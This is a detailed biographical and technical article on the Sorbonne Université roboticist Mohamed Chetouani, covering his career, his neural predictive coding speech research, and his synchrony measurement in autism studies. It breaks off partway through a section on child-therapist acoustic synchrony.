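# Mohamed Chetouani: from speech processing to social robotics at ISIR, Sorbonne Université

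## Education, academic posts and offices

Mohamed Chetouani is a professor at Sorbonne Université in Paris, where he applies signal processing and machine learning to human-machine interaction. He works at the university's Institut des Systèmes Intelligents et de Robotique (ISIR) and became its deputy director in early 2024. He studies how machines can measure people's behaviour towards one another, and how robots can take part in such interactions and learn from them. The applications are mostly in psychiatry, psychology, social neuroscience and education.

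The terms "social robot" and "social signal processing" come up throughout his career. A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or similar behaviour. Pepper, the wheeled humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, is a well-known example. Social signal processing is the automatic analysis of the behaviour by which people communicate, such as gaze, gesture and tone of voice. Usually, cameras and microphones record an encounter, software reduces the recording to numbers (the pitch of a voice, the direction of a face), and a classifier turns those numbers into a judgement, for instance that a child is paying attention. In his slides for a talk in Toulouse, *Social Learning during Human-Robot Joint Action*, Chetouani described this as a passage from signal processing to the interpretation of behaviour. He also stressed that the partners influence each other, which means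 that a program that analyses only one of them misses part of what it is supposed to measure.

### Training and appointments

Chetouani came to social robotics from speech processing. His first research degree was a DEA in robotics and intelligent systems, according to the author notes in *Extraction de caractéristiques non linéaire et discriminente* (Gas, Zarader and Chetouani, 2007). The DEA was a one-year master's-level degree that French students took before starting a doctorate. He completed his doctorate in 2004 at Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC, also known as Paris 6). His thesis, *Codage neuro-prédictif pour l'extraction de caractéristiques de signaux de parole*, was on extracting features from speech with neural networks. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Mohamed Chetouani* page lists Jean-Luc Zarader as his adviser.

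Zarader had been a professor at UPMC since 2002. He and Bruno Gas, the third author of the 2007 article, worked on speech and other signals. Both had studied lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Zarader had also studied ultrasound. Training with researchers who worked on several kinds of signal may have made Chetouani's later move to gaze and movement easier.

*A New Nonlinear speaker parameterization algorithm for speaker identification* (Chetouani, Faundez-Zanuy and colleagues, 2004), a conference paper from the year of the thesis, lists its three Paris authors at LISIF, a UPMC laboratory for instruments and systems. Marcos Faundez-Zanuy taught at the polytechnic school in Mataró, near Barcelona. Chetouani was a visiting researcher there and at the University of Stirling in Scotland before 2007, but it isn't clear whether these stays were part of his doctorate or came after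 it. Any postdoctoral period was short, because UPMC had made him a *maître de conférences* by 2005.

French universities have two main permanent ranks for people who both teach and do research. The lower is *maître de conférences*, roughly an associate professor, and the higher is *professeur des universités*, or full professor. Between the two, academics usually obtain the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, a qualification above the doctorate that allows them to supervise doctoral students in their own right. Candidates for it present the research they have done since their doctorate. Stéphane Doncieux, now ISIR's director, followed the normal sequence, becoming a *maître de conférences* in 2004, obtaining the habilitation in 2010 and becoming a professor in 2012.

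Chetouani's habilitation, in engineering sciences, appears to date from 2011 and is titled *Traitement du signal social et robotique personnelle* (social signal processing and personal robotics). The same year, Fabien Ringeval finished a doctorate at UPMC with Chetouani as adviser. It is less clear when Chetouani became a full professor. He held that rank by April 2018, when he gave an invited talk in Grenoble, and he already signed the Toulouse slides as a professor of UPMC, a name the university lost in 2018.

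UPMC, which taught science and medicine, merged with Université Paris-Sorbonne, which taught the humanities, to form Sorbonne Université. Sorbonne Université's *Bilan de mandature* (2025), a report by the deans of its science and engineering faculty, describes the result as a research university of three faculties with very different cultures and histories. For Chetouani, the merger meant a change in his employer's name. He has held all his permanent posts at UPMC or its successor.

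His only known long stay elsewhere since then was in 2016, as a visiting professor with the Human Media Interaction group at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. That year he, Khiet Truong, Vanessa Evers and others published a method for detecting how engaged children are when they play in groups.

### ISIR and its teams

ISIR is a *unité mixte de recherche*, the standard French arrangement in which a university and a national research body jointly run a laboratory. The national register, RNSR's *ISIR Institut des Systèmes Intelligents et de Robotique* (2024), lists two partners: Sorbonne Université and CNRS, the state agency for research in all fields. Sorbonne Université's page, *Institut des systèmes intelligents et de robotique*, also lists Inserm, the agency for medical research. The staff include engineers, computer scientists and life scientists, and their work ranges from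 surgical robots to models of animal behaviour.

The institute dates from 2007. According to LAAS's *ISIR* page, it grew out of three Paris groups: a robotics laboratory, the AnimatLab group from the computer science laboratory LIP6, and LISIF's group on perception and connectionist (neural) networks. Gas and Zarader both went to ISIR, and Chetouani very probably also arrived through the merger, without changing jobs. Doncieux did his doctorate at AnimatLab, so the present director and his deputy come from two of the three founding groups.

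At ISIR, Chetouani has belonged to successive teams whose names reflect his changing interests. RISC, a CNRS directory, lists him in a team for perception and movement. By 2018 he headed IMI2S (Interaction, Multimodal Integration and Social Signal), where "multimodal" means combining several channels, such as sound and image. *Interpersonal Human Machine Interaction* (2018), Université Grenoble Alpes' announcement of his Grenoble talk, describes some of his work at the time: detecting engagement when several people interact with a robot, detecting personality traits, and having machines learn tasks.

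By 2020 he was head of PIRoS (Perception, Interaction et Robotique Sociales), according to the organisers of CIRCE, a robotics workshop. In this name "social" describes robotics, where earlier it had described signals. His biography in *Automatic Context-Driven Inference of Engagement in HMI* (Salam, Celiktutan and colleagues, 2022), a survey he co-authored, lists him as affiliated with PIRoS but no longer mentions the headship. He may have handed it on by then, though an author biography is weak evidence of that.

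PIRoS ceased to be a separate team at the start of 2024. ISIR (2024) announced Doncieux as its new director, Chetouani as deputy director, and a new structure of five teams. The previous director, Guillaume Morel, a professor of robotics, had held the post since 2019, with Doncieux as his deputy. Chetouani's team is now ACIDE (Action, Cognition, Interaction and Embedded Decisions), led by Benoît Girard. Its members study how living or artificial agents behave in a changing environment that contains other agents. They run experiments on human and animal cognition, build models of it, and design interactive devices that adapt to their users. The other four teams work on robots in open environments, physical collaboration between people and devices, machine learning, and biomedical robotics.

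He therefore leads no team of his own at present, but helps run all five. He still publishes steadily, and his page on the institute's site, ISIR's *Mohamed Chetouani*, lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on autism, robots that detect their own failures, and using language models to plan actions.

### SMART and the wider networks

He was also deputy director of SMART ("Human/Machine/Human Interactions In The Digital Society") in 2018 and still held the post in 2020. SMART was a Laboratory of Excellence, or *labex*, a cluster of existing laboratories that share a research programme and a grant from the French state. Its head was Raja Chatila, a professor of robotics, AI and ethics who, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, directed ISIR at the same time. The theme suited Chetouani because it covered both how people interact with machines and how they interact with each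 other through machines.

Outside the university, he co-chaired the working group on human-robot interaction in the GDR Robotique, a CNRS network that connects French robotics laboratories. He was also deputy coordinator of the topic group on natural interaction with social robots in euRobotics, an association of European companies and research organisations. His 2018 biography lists both offices, but those from 2020 onwards list European training and AI networks instead. From 2018 he coordinated ANIMATAS, a European doctoral training network. He later joined the management board of the International AI Doctoral Academy, which the European networks of AI excellence centres set up, and became a member of the EU's network on human-centred AI.

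The profile *CHETOUANI Mohamed*, from Sorbonne Université's centre for artificial intelligence (SCAI), also lists him as coordinator of LiLLab, a national "living and learning lab" for neurodevelopment. It names the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), Uppsala University and Twente as his partners abroad, and SoftBank Robotics Europe as his industrial partner. His publications reflect some of these partnerships. He wrote several papers with Ginevra Castellano of Uppsala on "legible" robot motion, which lets an onlooker tell what the robot is about to do. In 2024 he and two colleagues described new hardware and perception software for Pepper.

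### The research ethics committee

His biographies differ most on his presidency of the university's research ethics committee. Salam and colleagues date it from 2019, as does the CHAI Workshop's *Mohamed Chetouani* page. The CIRCE organisers wrote that he had been president of an "Ethical Advisory Board" since 2020, and Robot4Learning's *Mohamed Chetouani* page gives the same date and almost the same name for the board.

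These are almost certainly the same body. Sorbonne Université's board of directors voted unanimously to create the Comité d'éthique de la recherche on 19 November 2019. A president who started then would have served only six weeks before his first full year, so either date makes sense. "Advisory" also fits, because the committee gives opinions and recommendations. Chetouani appears as its president in a national list of such committees from November 2021, Université de Reims Champagne-Ardenne's *Liste des CER de France membres de la fédération* (2021).

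Chetouani is no longer president of Sorbonne University's research ethics committee. The university's current page, *The Research ethics committee*, names Jean-Dominique Polack, a professor of acoustics, as president, and its interview *Jean-Dominique Polack* presents him as Chetouani's successor. In the university's more recent profile, *Mohamed Chetouani*, Chetouani "has chaired" the committee, while the SCAI profile still lists him as president and is out of date on this point.

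The date of the change is less certain. In the interview, Polack said that the committee was about to call for new members and had filled only three of its six seats for members of the public. In its *Appel à candidatures* (2024), Sorbonne Université sought three members of the public, with a deadline of 29 March 2024. If this is the call Polack meant, the handover took place by early 2024, around the time Chetouani joined ISIR's leadership.

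The committee reviews plans for non-interventional research on people in engineering, computing, the humanities and the social and cognitive sciences. Under French law, separate bodies, the *comités de protection des personnes*, review biomedical research. Studies that film volunteers while they talk to a robot are typical, so the committee Chetouani chaired reviewed work much like his own.

According to Polack, the committee's members first read a file at a meeting. Two rapporteurs then examine the ethical questions, including whether participants receive the information they need to decide and whether the statistical analysis makes sense. Meanwhile, the legal department and the data protection officer check the file against the law, particularly the EU's data protection regulation. The committee discusses their joint report and agrees on an opinion, which the first rapporteur drafts and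 the president reviews and validates.

By the time of the 2024 call, the committee had received 486 protocols and had issued or was preparing 995 opinions on them. This is about two opinions per protocol, so researchers probably often had to revise and resubmit their plans. According to Polack, almost 70% of applications came from the Paris public hospitals, even though the committee's remit excludes most biomedical research. The committee was only a few months old when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Chetouani, Chatila and others wrote about research ethics during the pandemic in a chapter for a 2021 university volume on the crisis.

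### Conferences, journals and awards

Conference organisers have considerable influence in computer science and robotics, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Programme chairs run the selection of papers, and general chairs are responsible for the whole event. In 2020, Chetouani was local co-chair of ICRA in Paris, the main international robotics conference of the engineers' association IEEE. The same year, he was programme co-chair of ICMI, the computing society ACM's conference on multimodal interaction, whose venue was Utrecht. He was a general chair of ICMI in 2023, when it held its 25th edition in Paris.

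Chetouani was general chair of VIHAR 2021, a meeting on "Vocal Interactivity in-and-between Humans, Animals and Robots". It is based on the idea that people who study birdsong, conversation and talking machines can learn from each other. He and his co-organisers edited a special issue of the journal *Interaction Studies* under the same title, which appeared in 2023. It includes a paper he wrote with Eric Bolo and others that compares the emotion software detects in call-centre customers' voices with the satisfaction those customers report. His other confirmed editorial work for a journal is a 2022 editorial on robots for learning, written with Wafa Johal and Tony Belpaeme, in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*.

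The SCAI profile lists his awards. In 2016 the French science magazine *La Recherche* named him in its list of thirty researchers under forty, "La Jeune Garde de la Science", and one of his papers was nominated for best technical paper at RO-MAN, an IEEE conference on communication between robots and people. He received a best paper award at ICMI in 2021.

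## Predicting speech with neural networks

Chetouani's doctoral research was on feature extraction, an early step in speech recognition. A digital recording is a series of samples, or measurements of the sound wave, and most of his test recordings had 16,000 per second. A recogniser cuts this series into frames of 10 to 20 milliseconds and describes each frame with a set of numbers, usually 12 or 16, called features. It then matches the features to phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and searches for the most likely words. These later steps cannot use any information that the features leave out.

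In the early 2000s, engineers mostly designed speech features by hand. Current speech technology relies on large neural networks that learn features from raw, unlabelled recordings, as Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*.

### Linear prediction and its limits

Chetouani's starting point was linear predictive coding (LPC), which treats each sample as a weighted sum of the samples just before it:

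$$y_k = \sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} a_i\, y_{k-i} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the current sample, $\lambda$ is the number of earlier samples used, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the prediction error. For each frame, the program finds the weights $a_i$ that minimize the squared error, and these weights are the features. LPC assumes that a noise source drives a filter, the vocal tract. The weights roughly describe that filter, so they depend on the shape of the mouth and throat, which differs from one phoneme to another.

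The usual features at the time were instead mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC). To compute them, a program measures the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly like those of human hearing, takes logarithms, and compresses the result with a cosine transform. Gas, Chetouani and Zarader wrote in *Extraction de caractéristiques non linéaire et discriminante* that researchers had generally considered feature extraction a solved problem since the 1980s, mainly because MFCC were robust and simple to use.

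They thought nonlinear prediction could still improve on LPC because the voice is not a linear system. For example, the wave that the vocal folds produce changes shape as it gets louder, and air turbulence adds noise. They cited an experiment by Thyssen and colleagues, who applied LPC to a voiced sound, then repeatedly to the remaining error. The fifth filter could predict nothing more, but a nonlinear predictor could still predict part of what was left. Voiced sounds, such as vowels and /b/, are those in which the vocal folds vibrate, and they make up about 60% of speech. A nonlinear method has less to offer for unvoiced sounds such as /s/ and /p/, which the linear model already describes well.

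A neural network can serve as the nonlinear predictor, but it has too many weights to use as features. LPC with 16 past samples gives 16 numbers per frame, while a network with 16 inputs and 8 hidden units has 145 weights. A frame in these experiments typically had 256 samples, very little data for estimating that many weights. Volterra filters, which add products of samples to LPC's weighted sum, also have too many coefficients, needing 65 where LPC needs 10.

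### How Neural Predictive Coding works

Neural Predictive Coding (NPC) uses a network as the predictor but takes only its last layer of weights as features. The predicted sample is

$$\hat{y}_k = F_{w,a}(\mathbf{y}_k) = H_a(G_w(\mathbf{y}_k))$$

where $\mathbf{y}_k$ is the list of preceding samples. $G_w$ is the hidden layer, with weights $w$: each of its units takes a weighted sum of the past samples and passes it through an S-shaped function. $H_a$ is the output unit, which combines the results using the weights $a$.

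The method has two phases. In the first, the program learns all the weights from a collection of training sounds by minimising the squared prediction error. The sounds share one hidden layer $w$, but each has its own output weights $a$, which the program then discards. In the second phase, it keeps $w$ fixed and fits only $a$ to a new sound, and these fitted weights are the features. A network with 12 hidden units gives 12 features, however many past samples it takes as input.

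$w$ is meant to capture what speech sounds have in common, and $a$ what is particular to each. Gas and his co-authors supported this with Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem that one can build any continuous function of several variables from sums of functions of one variable, with part of the construction the same for every function. However, the functions in the theorem can be extremely irregular, while the units of a network are smooth. Gas and his co-authors acknowledged this objection, and I think the theorem can only be a motivation for the method.

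NPC predicted speech slightly better than LPC. On telephone recordings of six phonemes, Gas and colleagues measured an average prediction gain of 6.77 decibels for NPC and 6.39 for LPC. The improvement was larger for the vowel /aa/ than for the unvoiced /s/, as the theory suggests. But the NPC predictor had 156 adjustable weights and the LPC filter had only 12, and they pointed out that this difference alone could explain the improvement.

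The method predates Chetouani's work. Bruno Gas and Chetouani's adviser, Jean-Luc Zarader, had already published a version in *Neural Predictive Coding* (Zarader, Gas and colleagues, 1997). Chetouani's own papers build on the model in *A New Approach To Speech Coding* (Gas, Zarader and Chavy, 2000). Cyril Chavy also co-authored Chetouani's 2002 paper. The 2000 model could already use phoneme labels during training, and Chetouani joined the group's work on making the features better at distinguishing phonemes.

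### Separating the phonemes

A network can predict speech well and still give features that are poor for classification. In a version called NPC-2, each class of phoneme has a single set of output weights during the first phase, so there is one model for /b/, one for /d/ and so on. Nothing prevents the /b/ model from predicting /d/ almost as well as /b/, though. Chetouani, Gas and colleagues, in *Neural Predictive Coding for Speech Discriminant Feature Extraction* (2002), therefore trained the network to maximise a ratio of errors:

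$$\Gamma = \frac{Q_d}{(M-1)\,Q_m}$$

$M$ is the number of classes. $Q_m$ is the total error when each class's own model predicts its sounds, and $Q_d$ is the total error when the models of the other classes predict them. Each sound has $M-1$ wrong models, so dividing $Q_d$ by $M-1$ puts the two totals on the same scale. Suppose there are three classes, and each class has an error of 1 with its own model and 1.5 with each of the other two. Then $Q_m = 3$, $Q_d = 9$ and $\Gamma = 1.5$. If $\Gamma$ were 1, the wrong models would predict as well as the right one. They called this version DFE-NPC, for "discriminant feature extraction".

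Chetouani, Gas and Zarader (2003), in *Maximization of the modelisation error ratio for neural predictive coding*, added a theoretical argument for maximising the ratio. Under certain assumptions, including that the prediction error is Gaussian white noise, maximising the ratio is equivalent to maximising mutual information, an established criterion for training classifiers. The argument covers only the first phase. In the second, the phoneme is not identified for the program, so it can only minimise the ordinary prediction error, and nothing guarantees that the features stay well separated.

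The 2002 experiment used phonemes from TIMIT, a standard collection of American English recordings. Every method produced 12 features per frame, which the same kind of small neural network then classified. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. RASTA-PLP is a form of linear prediction adapted to human hearing.

| Phonemes | LPC | MFCC | RASTA-PLP | NPC-2 | DFE-NPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
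| Vowels /aa ae ey ow/ | 56.23 | 58.25 | 59.25 | 62.95 | 65.25 |
| /b d g/ | 57.28 | 62 | 64 | 70.4 | 73 |
| /p t q/ | 62.3 | 66.6 | 68.33 | 65 | 70.3 |

The /q/ is probably a misprint for /k/, which appears in the group's later papers. DFE-NPC came first in every row, but the sets were small, with 500 examples for the vowels and 100 for each group of consonants. On /p t q/, it led MFCC by fewer than four examples in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The 11-point lead on /b d g/ is more suggestive, and the 7-point lead on vowels is the most convincing because the vowel set is larger.

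The 2007 article used 500 test frames per group, and the results were less favourable for consonants. DFE-NPC still led MFCC on vowels, with 65.25% against 58%. On /p t k/ the lead shrank to 69.67% against 68%, and only with a training rule that kept adjusting the balance between prediction and discrimination. With a fixed balance, DFE-NPC scored 66.33%, below MFCC. On /b d g/ it scored 70.1%, practically the same as the 70.2% of NPC-2, so the error ratio made no difference there.

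The second phase was also prone to overfitting, because one frame has so few samples. On /b d g/, NPC-2 scored 70% after 5 iterations of fitting the output weights, 56% after 20 and 48% after 500. MFCC scored 62.3% on the same phonemes. The group adopted 20 iterations as a rule of thumb, but NPC-2 had already fallen behind MFCC by then, so its lead on these consonants seems to depend on stopping very early.

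A broader test, in *Une architecture modulaire pour l'extraction de caractéristiques en reconnaissance de phonèmes* by Chetouani, Gas and Zarader, gave a bigger margin. Their system first sorted sounds into families such as nasals and fricatives, then passed each sound to a DFE-NPC network specialised in its family. It recognised 61.65% of phonemes, against 51.25% for MFCC, with 300 test examples per class. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large, but the sorting step may, since the MFCC system had no equivalent.

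The group also tried NPC in a more complete recogniser, with ten words and 19 test speakers. MFCC scored 68% on clean recordings, against 63% for NPC, but on telephone recordings NPC scored 63% and MFCC 52%. The telephone result was more interesting for practical use, because recognisers of the time did much worse on telephone speech. But it comes from only 190 spoken words, and the group noted that the recogniser was far from its best configuration.

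### Recognising speakers

In 2004 Chetouani and Marcos Faundez-Zanuy applied NPC to a different problem, identifying which of a set of known people is speaking. They tested it on 49 speakers, who each read aloud for a minute to provide training data and then supplied five test sentences of two or three seconds each. For each speaker, the program trained the hidden layer of a separate NPC network on 12 seconds of that person's speech. To identify who spoke a test sentence, the program computed features with all 49 networks and chose the speaker whose stored statistics matched best.

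With random starting weights in the second phase, NPC identified 61.63% of the sentences, compared with 97.55% for MFCC. When Chetouani and colleagues instead started the fitting from the LPC solution, treating the network as if it were linear, the score rose to 100%. With a second way of comparing speakers, the random start scored 88.57%, MFCC scored 95.69%, and the linear start again reached 100%.

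The starting point probably matters so much because different sets of weights can make a network behave the same way. Two recordings of the same voice can then give quite different features, even if the predictions are equally good. Starting each fit from the linear solution removes much of this arbitrariness.

The test was too small to establish that NPC was better than MFCC. It used 245 sentences, five from each of 49 speakers. NPC got all of them right and MFCC got 239 (97.55%), a difference of six. If all the sentences were independent and the two methods equally good, a six-to-nil split would occur about 3% of the time. But sentences from the same speaker were not independent, and two people with hard-to-identify voices could account for all six errors. A perfect score on 245 sentences is also compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The linear start did improve on the random start,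 since the difference of 94 sentences is far too large to be luck.

When the researchers combined features, adding the randomly started NPC to MFCC raised the score from 97.55% to 98.78%, but adding plain LPC, which uses no neural network, raised it to 99.18%. In a companion paper, *A new nonlinear feature extraction algorithm for speaker verification* (2004), Chetouani, Gas and colleagues tested whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Again, the random start did worse and the linear start beat the usual features.

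### The nonlinear speech community

COST Action 277, a European network on nonlinear speech processing that ran from 2001 to 2005, supported the collaboration with Faundez-Zanuy. COST is an intergovernmental framework that coordinates national research. In *Future Work in COST Action 277 on Nonlinear Speech Processing*, Chollet, Faundez-Zanuy and colleagues listed twelve participating countries, along with working groups on speech analysis, synthesis, coding and recognition. They argued that recognising words and recognising speakers should require different features, because word recognition has to ignore differences between voices and speaker recognition depends on them. Most systems used the same features for both. The separate network for each speaker in the 2004 experiment was one way to act on this argument.

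Amir Hussain, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, was another member of this community. Chetouani's 2002 paper cited work by both Hussain and Faundez-Zanuy on nonlinear prediction. In 2005 the three published an overview of the field with Gas, *Non-linear predictive models for speech processing*.

In May 2007 Chetouani, Hussain, Gas, Zarader and Maurice Milgram organised the NOLISP workshop on nonlinear speech processing in Paris. The International Speech Communication Association's call for papers, *NOLISP'07* (2006), lists Le Croisic and Barcelona as the hosts of the 2003 and 2005 meetings. The Paris programme had 32 accepted papers, and the organisers published 24 of them in a book. Hussain was an invited speaker, Faundez-Zanuy presented work on speaker recognition, and Chetouani's group contributed a paper on using a genetic algorithm to choose frequency filters.

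In their preface to *Advances in Nonlinear Speech Processing*, the organisers, Chetouani, Hussain and colleagues (2007), called for new techniques "even if they do not match immediately the level of performance" of existing ones. This fairly describes NPC, which performed better than MFCC in some tests and worse in others. Chetouani and Hussain also edited a special issue of *Speech Communication* with Faundez-Zanuy, Gas, Zarader and Kuldip Paliwal. Their editorial, *Special issue on non-linear and non-conventional speech processing* (2009), opens with almost the same paragraph as the 2007 preface, including the remark about performance.

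## Measuring how people coordinate, and its use in autism research

After his doctorate, Chetouani turned from the phonemes in speech to its prosody, the melody, rhythm and loudness that can make the same words sound warm, bored or angry. This work had a practical use in child psychiatry because autism affects social communication from early childhood, and many autistic children have unusual prosody or hardly speak.

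His main clinical partner has been David Cohen, a professor of child psychiatry at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris who is also affiliated with ISIR. *Social Signal Processing and Socially Assistive Robotics in Developmental Disorders* (Chetouani, Boucenna and colleagues, 2017) describes an early project with Fabien Ringeval, Chetouani's doctoral student. Children imitated intonation patterns, and a program classified which pattern each child was producing. For almost all the patterns, the program was significantly less accurate with children who had language impairments, some of them autistic, than with typically developing children.

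### Infant-directed speech

Adults tend to speak to babies at a higher pitch, more slowly and with exaggerated intonation. Researchers call this motherese, or parentese, since fathers do it too. It holds a baby's attention, and the baby's reactions encourage the adult to continue. Researchers studying motherese therefore have to study the baby as well as the adult, which led Chetouani's group to move from studying single voices to studying pairs of people.

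The group first needed a program that could find motherese in home videos despite background noise and poor microphones. The program used both the MFCC that Chetouani's doctoral method had competed with and statistics on pitch, energy and duration. It modelled motherese and other speech as mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, separately for each kind of feature, then merged the two results.

Cohen, Cassel and colleagues (2013), in *Do Parentese Prosody and Fathers' Involvement in Interacting Facilitate Social Interaction*, reported that the program was 87.5% accurate in the original tests and 82% accurate on mothers whose voices were new to it. On 100 recordings of fathers, it was 74% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Conclusions about fathers' motherese are therefore less secure than those about mothers'.

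### What synchrony means

Interpersonal synchrony is the coordination in time of two people's behaviour. Chetouani, Cohen and others reviewed ways of measuring it in *Interpersonal Synchrony* (Delaherche, Chetouani and colleagues, 2012), a survey that researchers in the field still cite. They covered methods from several disciplines and stressed that synchrony involves several channels at once, such as voice and movement.

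A later chapter, *Interpersonal synchrony* (Chetouani, Delaherche and colleagues, 2017), defines synchrony more exactly, as the "dynamic and reciprocal adaptation of the temporal structure of behaviors between interactive partners". Synchrony concerns when people do things, while imitation concerns what they do. If one person crosses their arms and the other does the same a minute later, that is imitation with little synchrony. A listener who nods at the end of each of the speaker's sentences is in synchrony with the speaker but is not imitating them. The two often occur together, and the chapter says that the boundary between them can be unclear.

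Synchrony differs from mere correlation because it is reciprocal. Two strangers who tap their feet to the same song move together, but neither adapts to the other. An experiment by Jacqueline Nadel and others, which the chapter describes, shows that babies are sensitive to this difference from as early as two months. Babies watched their mothers on a screen, sometimes live and sometimes in a recording. The recorded mother behaved naturally but could not respond to the baby. Babies showed more distress during the recording, and they smiled and looked at their mothers again when the live image returned.

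### How to measure it

Psychologists traditionally measured synchrony by having trained observers code each gesture in a video or rate the whole scene. Coding is slow, and ratings are not always reliable. Delaherche and Chetouani found that judges agreed on pairs with very high or very low coordination but not on those in between.

The most common automatic method starts with a signal from each partner, such as the amount of movement in each video frame. It then calculates the correlation between the two signals within a short window, shifting one of them in time:

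$$r_w(\tau) = \operatorname{corr}\,(x_t,\; y_{t+\tau}), \quad t \in w$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two signals, $w$ is the window and $\tau$ is the time lag. The lag is necessary because people usually respond after a delay. The window slides along the recording because coordination varies over time.

The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how much a therapist and a child move in each of six seconds, on a scale from 1 to 5.

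| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapist | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With no lag, the correlation is −0.79, as if the child moved mainly when the therapist was still. With a lag of one second, the therapist's first five values (1, 5, 2, 4, 1) line up with the child's last five (2, 5, 2, 4, 1), and the correlation is 0.97. The child seems to follow the therapist by about a second. If the correlation were highest at a negative lag, the therapist would be following the child.

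Suppose the program takes the highest correlation in each window, averages these over the session, and gets 0.62. The highest of several correlations is usually positive even for people who have never met, so researchers compare this score with those from pseudo-interactions, which pair each therapist's recording with that of a child from a different session. If 1,000 such pairs average 0.45, and 30 of them reach 0.62 or more, chance would produce a score at least that high about 3% of the time.

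This test rules out coincidence, but not outside events that affect both partners. A toy that suddenly lights up can make both people in a room move, and the shuffled pairs would not share that event. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of coordination in time than of the partners adapting to each other. Chetouani and his co-authors also criticized such methods because most give a single score for the whole interaction, which does not show what happened at any particular moment.

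### Home videos of infants who later developed autism

Much of the group's autism research used an archive of home videos at the Stella Maris institute in Pisa, where Filippo Muratori was the main partner. Doctors rarely diagnose autism in the first year of life, so films that families made before any diagnosis can show how early differences appear.

*Intérêts de l'étude des interactions précoces mère-bébé par des méthodes automatisées* (Cohen, Viaux and colleagues, 2016) summarised a first analysis that the team had published in 2011. It compared 15 infants who later developed autism, 15 with typical development and 12 with intellectual disability. The researchers looked for moments when one partner acted within three seconds of the other. Over the first 18 months, the autism group's interactions became less and less like the typical group's. The interactions of the infants with intellectual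 disability remained about as similar to the typical group's throughout, which suggests that slower development alone does not explain the change in the autism group.

The 2013 study added the motherese detector. It started with 15 infants who later developed autism and 15 typical infants, but excluded one from each group because of poor sound. Observers who did not know the diagnoses coded the infants' behaviour, and the researchers counted what each infant did within three seconds of a parent's vocalisation. In the first six months, infants who later developed autism made 48 responses per 100 parental vocalisations, compared with 61 for typical infants. After the first birthday, the gap was proportionally larger for "intersubjective" responses, in which an infant shares attention or experience with another person. Infants who later developed autism made 8 of these per 100 vocalisations,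 compared with 18 for typical infants.

Infants in both groups responded more to motherese than to other speech. The model's coefficient for motherese was 0.16 for responses of any kind and 0.52 for "receptive" ones, such as looking or smiling at someone. If the model was logistic, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of these responses were about 17% and 68% higher with motherese. The link with receptive responses also held within the autism group.

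The researchers had expected parents to use less motherese over time with infants who responded less, but they found no such difference between the groups. Fathers whose infants later developed autism spoke to them more than other fathers did. The detector's weak performance on men did not affect this result, because human annotators identified who was speaking. Cohen and his co-authors suggested that parents sensed a difference and tried harder, and they warned against reading the results as evidence that parenting causes autism.

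The study cannot show whether motherese facilitates interaction, which is the question in its title. Parents may use motherese when a baby is already attentive, in which case the baby's mood would explain both the motherese and the interaction. Families also choose what to film, and people rarely film a baby who is ignoring them. The finding about fathers (p = 0.03) is tentative because each group had only 14 infants and the result was not tested on a second set of families.

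The team hoped to turn the detector into a treatment tool through MICHELANGELO, a European Union research project on technology for autism. The tool would give adults feedback on their prosody during therapy sessions so that they could make it more like motherese. In a review written with the project's study group, Sofiane Boucenna, Chetouani and others concluded that most technologies for autism had not got beyond proof-of-concept studies.

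### Mothers, fathers and movement

The group also studied interactions in which the clinical concern was the parent's behaviour. In a study of severe maternal neglect, also summarised by Cohen, Viaux and colleagues, researchers filmed 20 mothers playing freely for four minutes with their children, aged 13 to 36 months. Ten pairs were at very high risk because of neglect, and ten were controls. Ordinary and 3D cameras tracked the distance between mother's and child's heads, how long they faced each other, and how their movements alternated, overlapped and paused.

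These measures correlated with expert ratings of the interaction, and a classifier that used only movement data sorted all 20 pairs correctly. Even if the researchers tested the classifier on pairs it had not seen in training, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The data also included how much each person moved individually, so the perfect score doesn't establish that coordination distinguished the groups. A clinic would need results from many new families before using such a system, particularly because a wrong answer could influence whether a child stays at home.

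A study with the psychologist Ruth Feldman's team was better designed to show cause and effect. Fathers inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, on one occasion and a placebo on another, then played with their babies, who were about six months old. Oxytocin changed how fathers moved their heads relative to the baby, but had no apparent effect on vocalisations or turn-taking. The babies' oxytocin also rose when their fathers had received the hormone, and this rise correlated strongly with the fathers' head movements. Whether these movements caused the babies' response is less certain than oxytocin's effect on the fathers, because the researchers did not vary the movements separately.

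### Children and their therapists

More recent studies have followed children through treatment. In *Child-therapist acoustic synchrony and response trajectories in autism intervention* (2025), Bertamini, Perzolli and colleagues studied 25 autistic preschoolers, 22 of them boys, at a University of Trento clinic run by Paola Venuti's group. The children received two to four hours of play-based therapy a week. The researchers analysed a one-hour session with each child at the start, after three months and after about a year.

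The outcome was the learning rate, measured as months of developmental progress per month of real time. A child who advances nine months on a standard developmental test over 12 months has a rate of 0.75, compared with 1 for typical development.

A neural network first labelled each second of sound as child or adult. Its balanced accuracy was 89% on 300 segments that a person checked. The researchers then computed acoustic features such as loudness and pitch, and compared the two voices using cross-recurrence analysis. Unlike the correlation method, this compares every moment of one voice with every moment of the other:

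$$R_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \le \varepsilon, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $x_i$ describes the child's voice around time $i$, $y_j$ describes the adult's around time $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that counts as a match. The share of ones in this grid is the recurrence rate. When a sequence in one voice resembles a sequence in the other, the ones form a diagonal line, and the share of ones on such lines is called determinism. Vertical lines form when a voice stays in a similar state for a while, and the share of ones on them is called laminarity.

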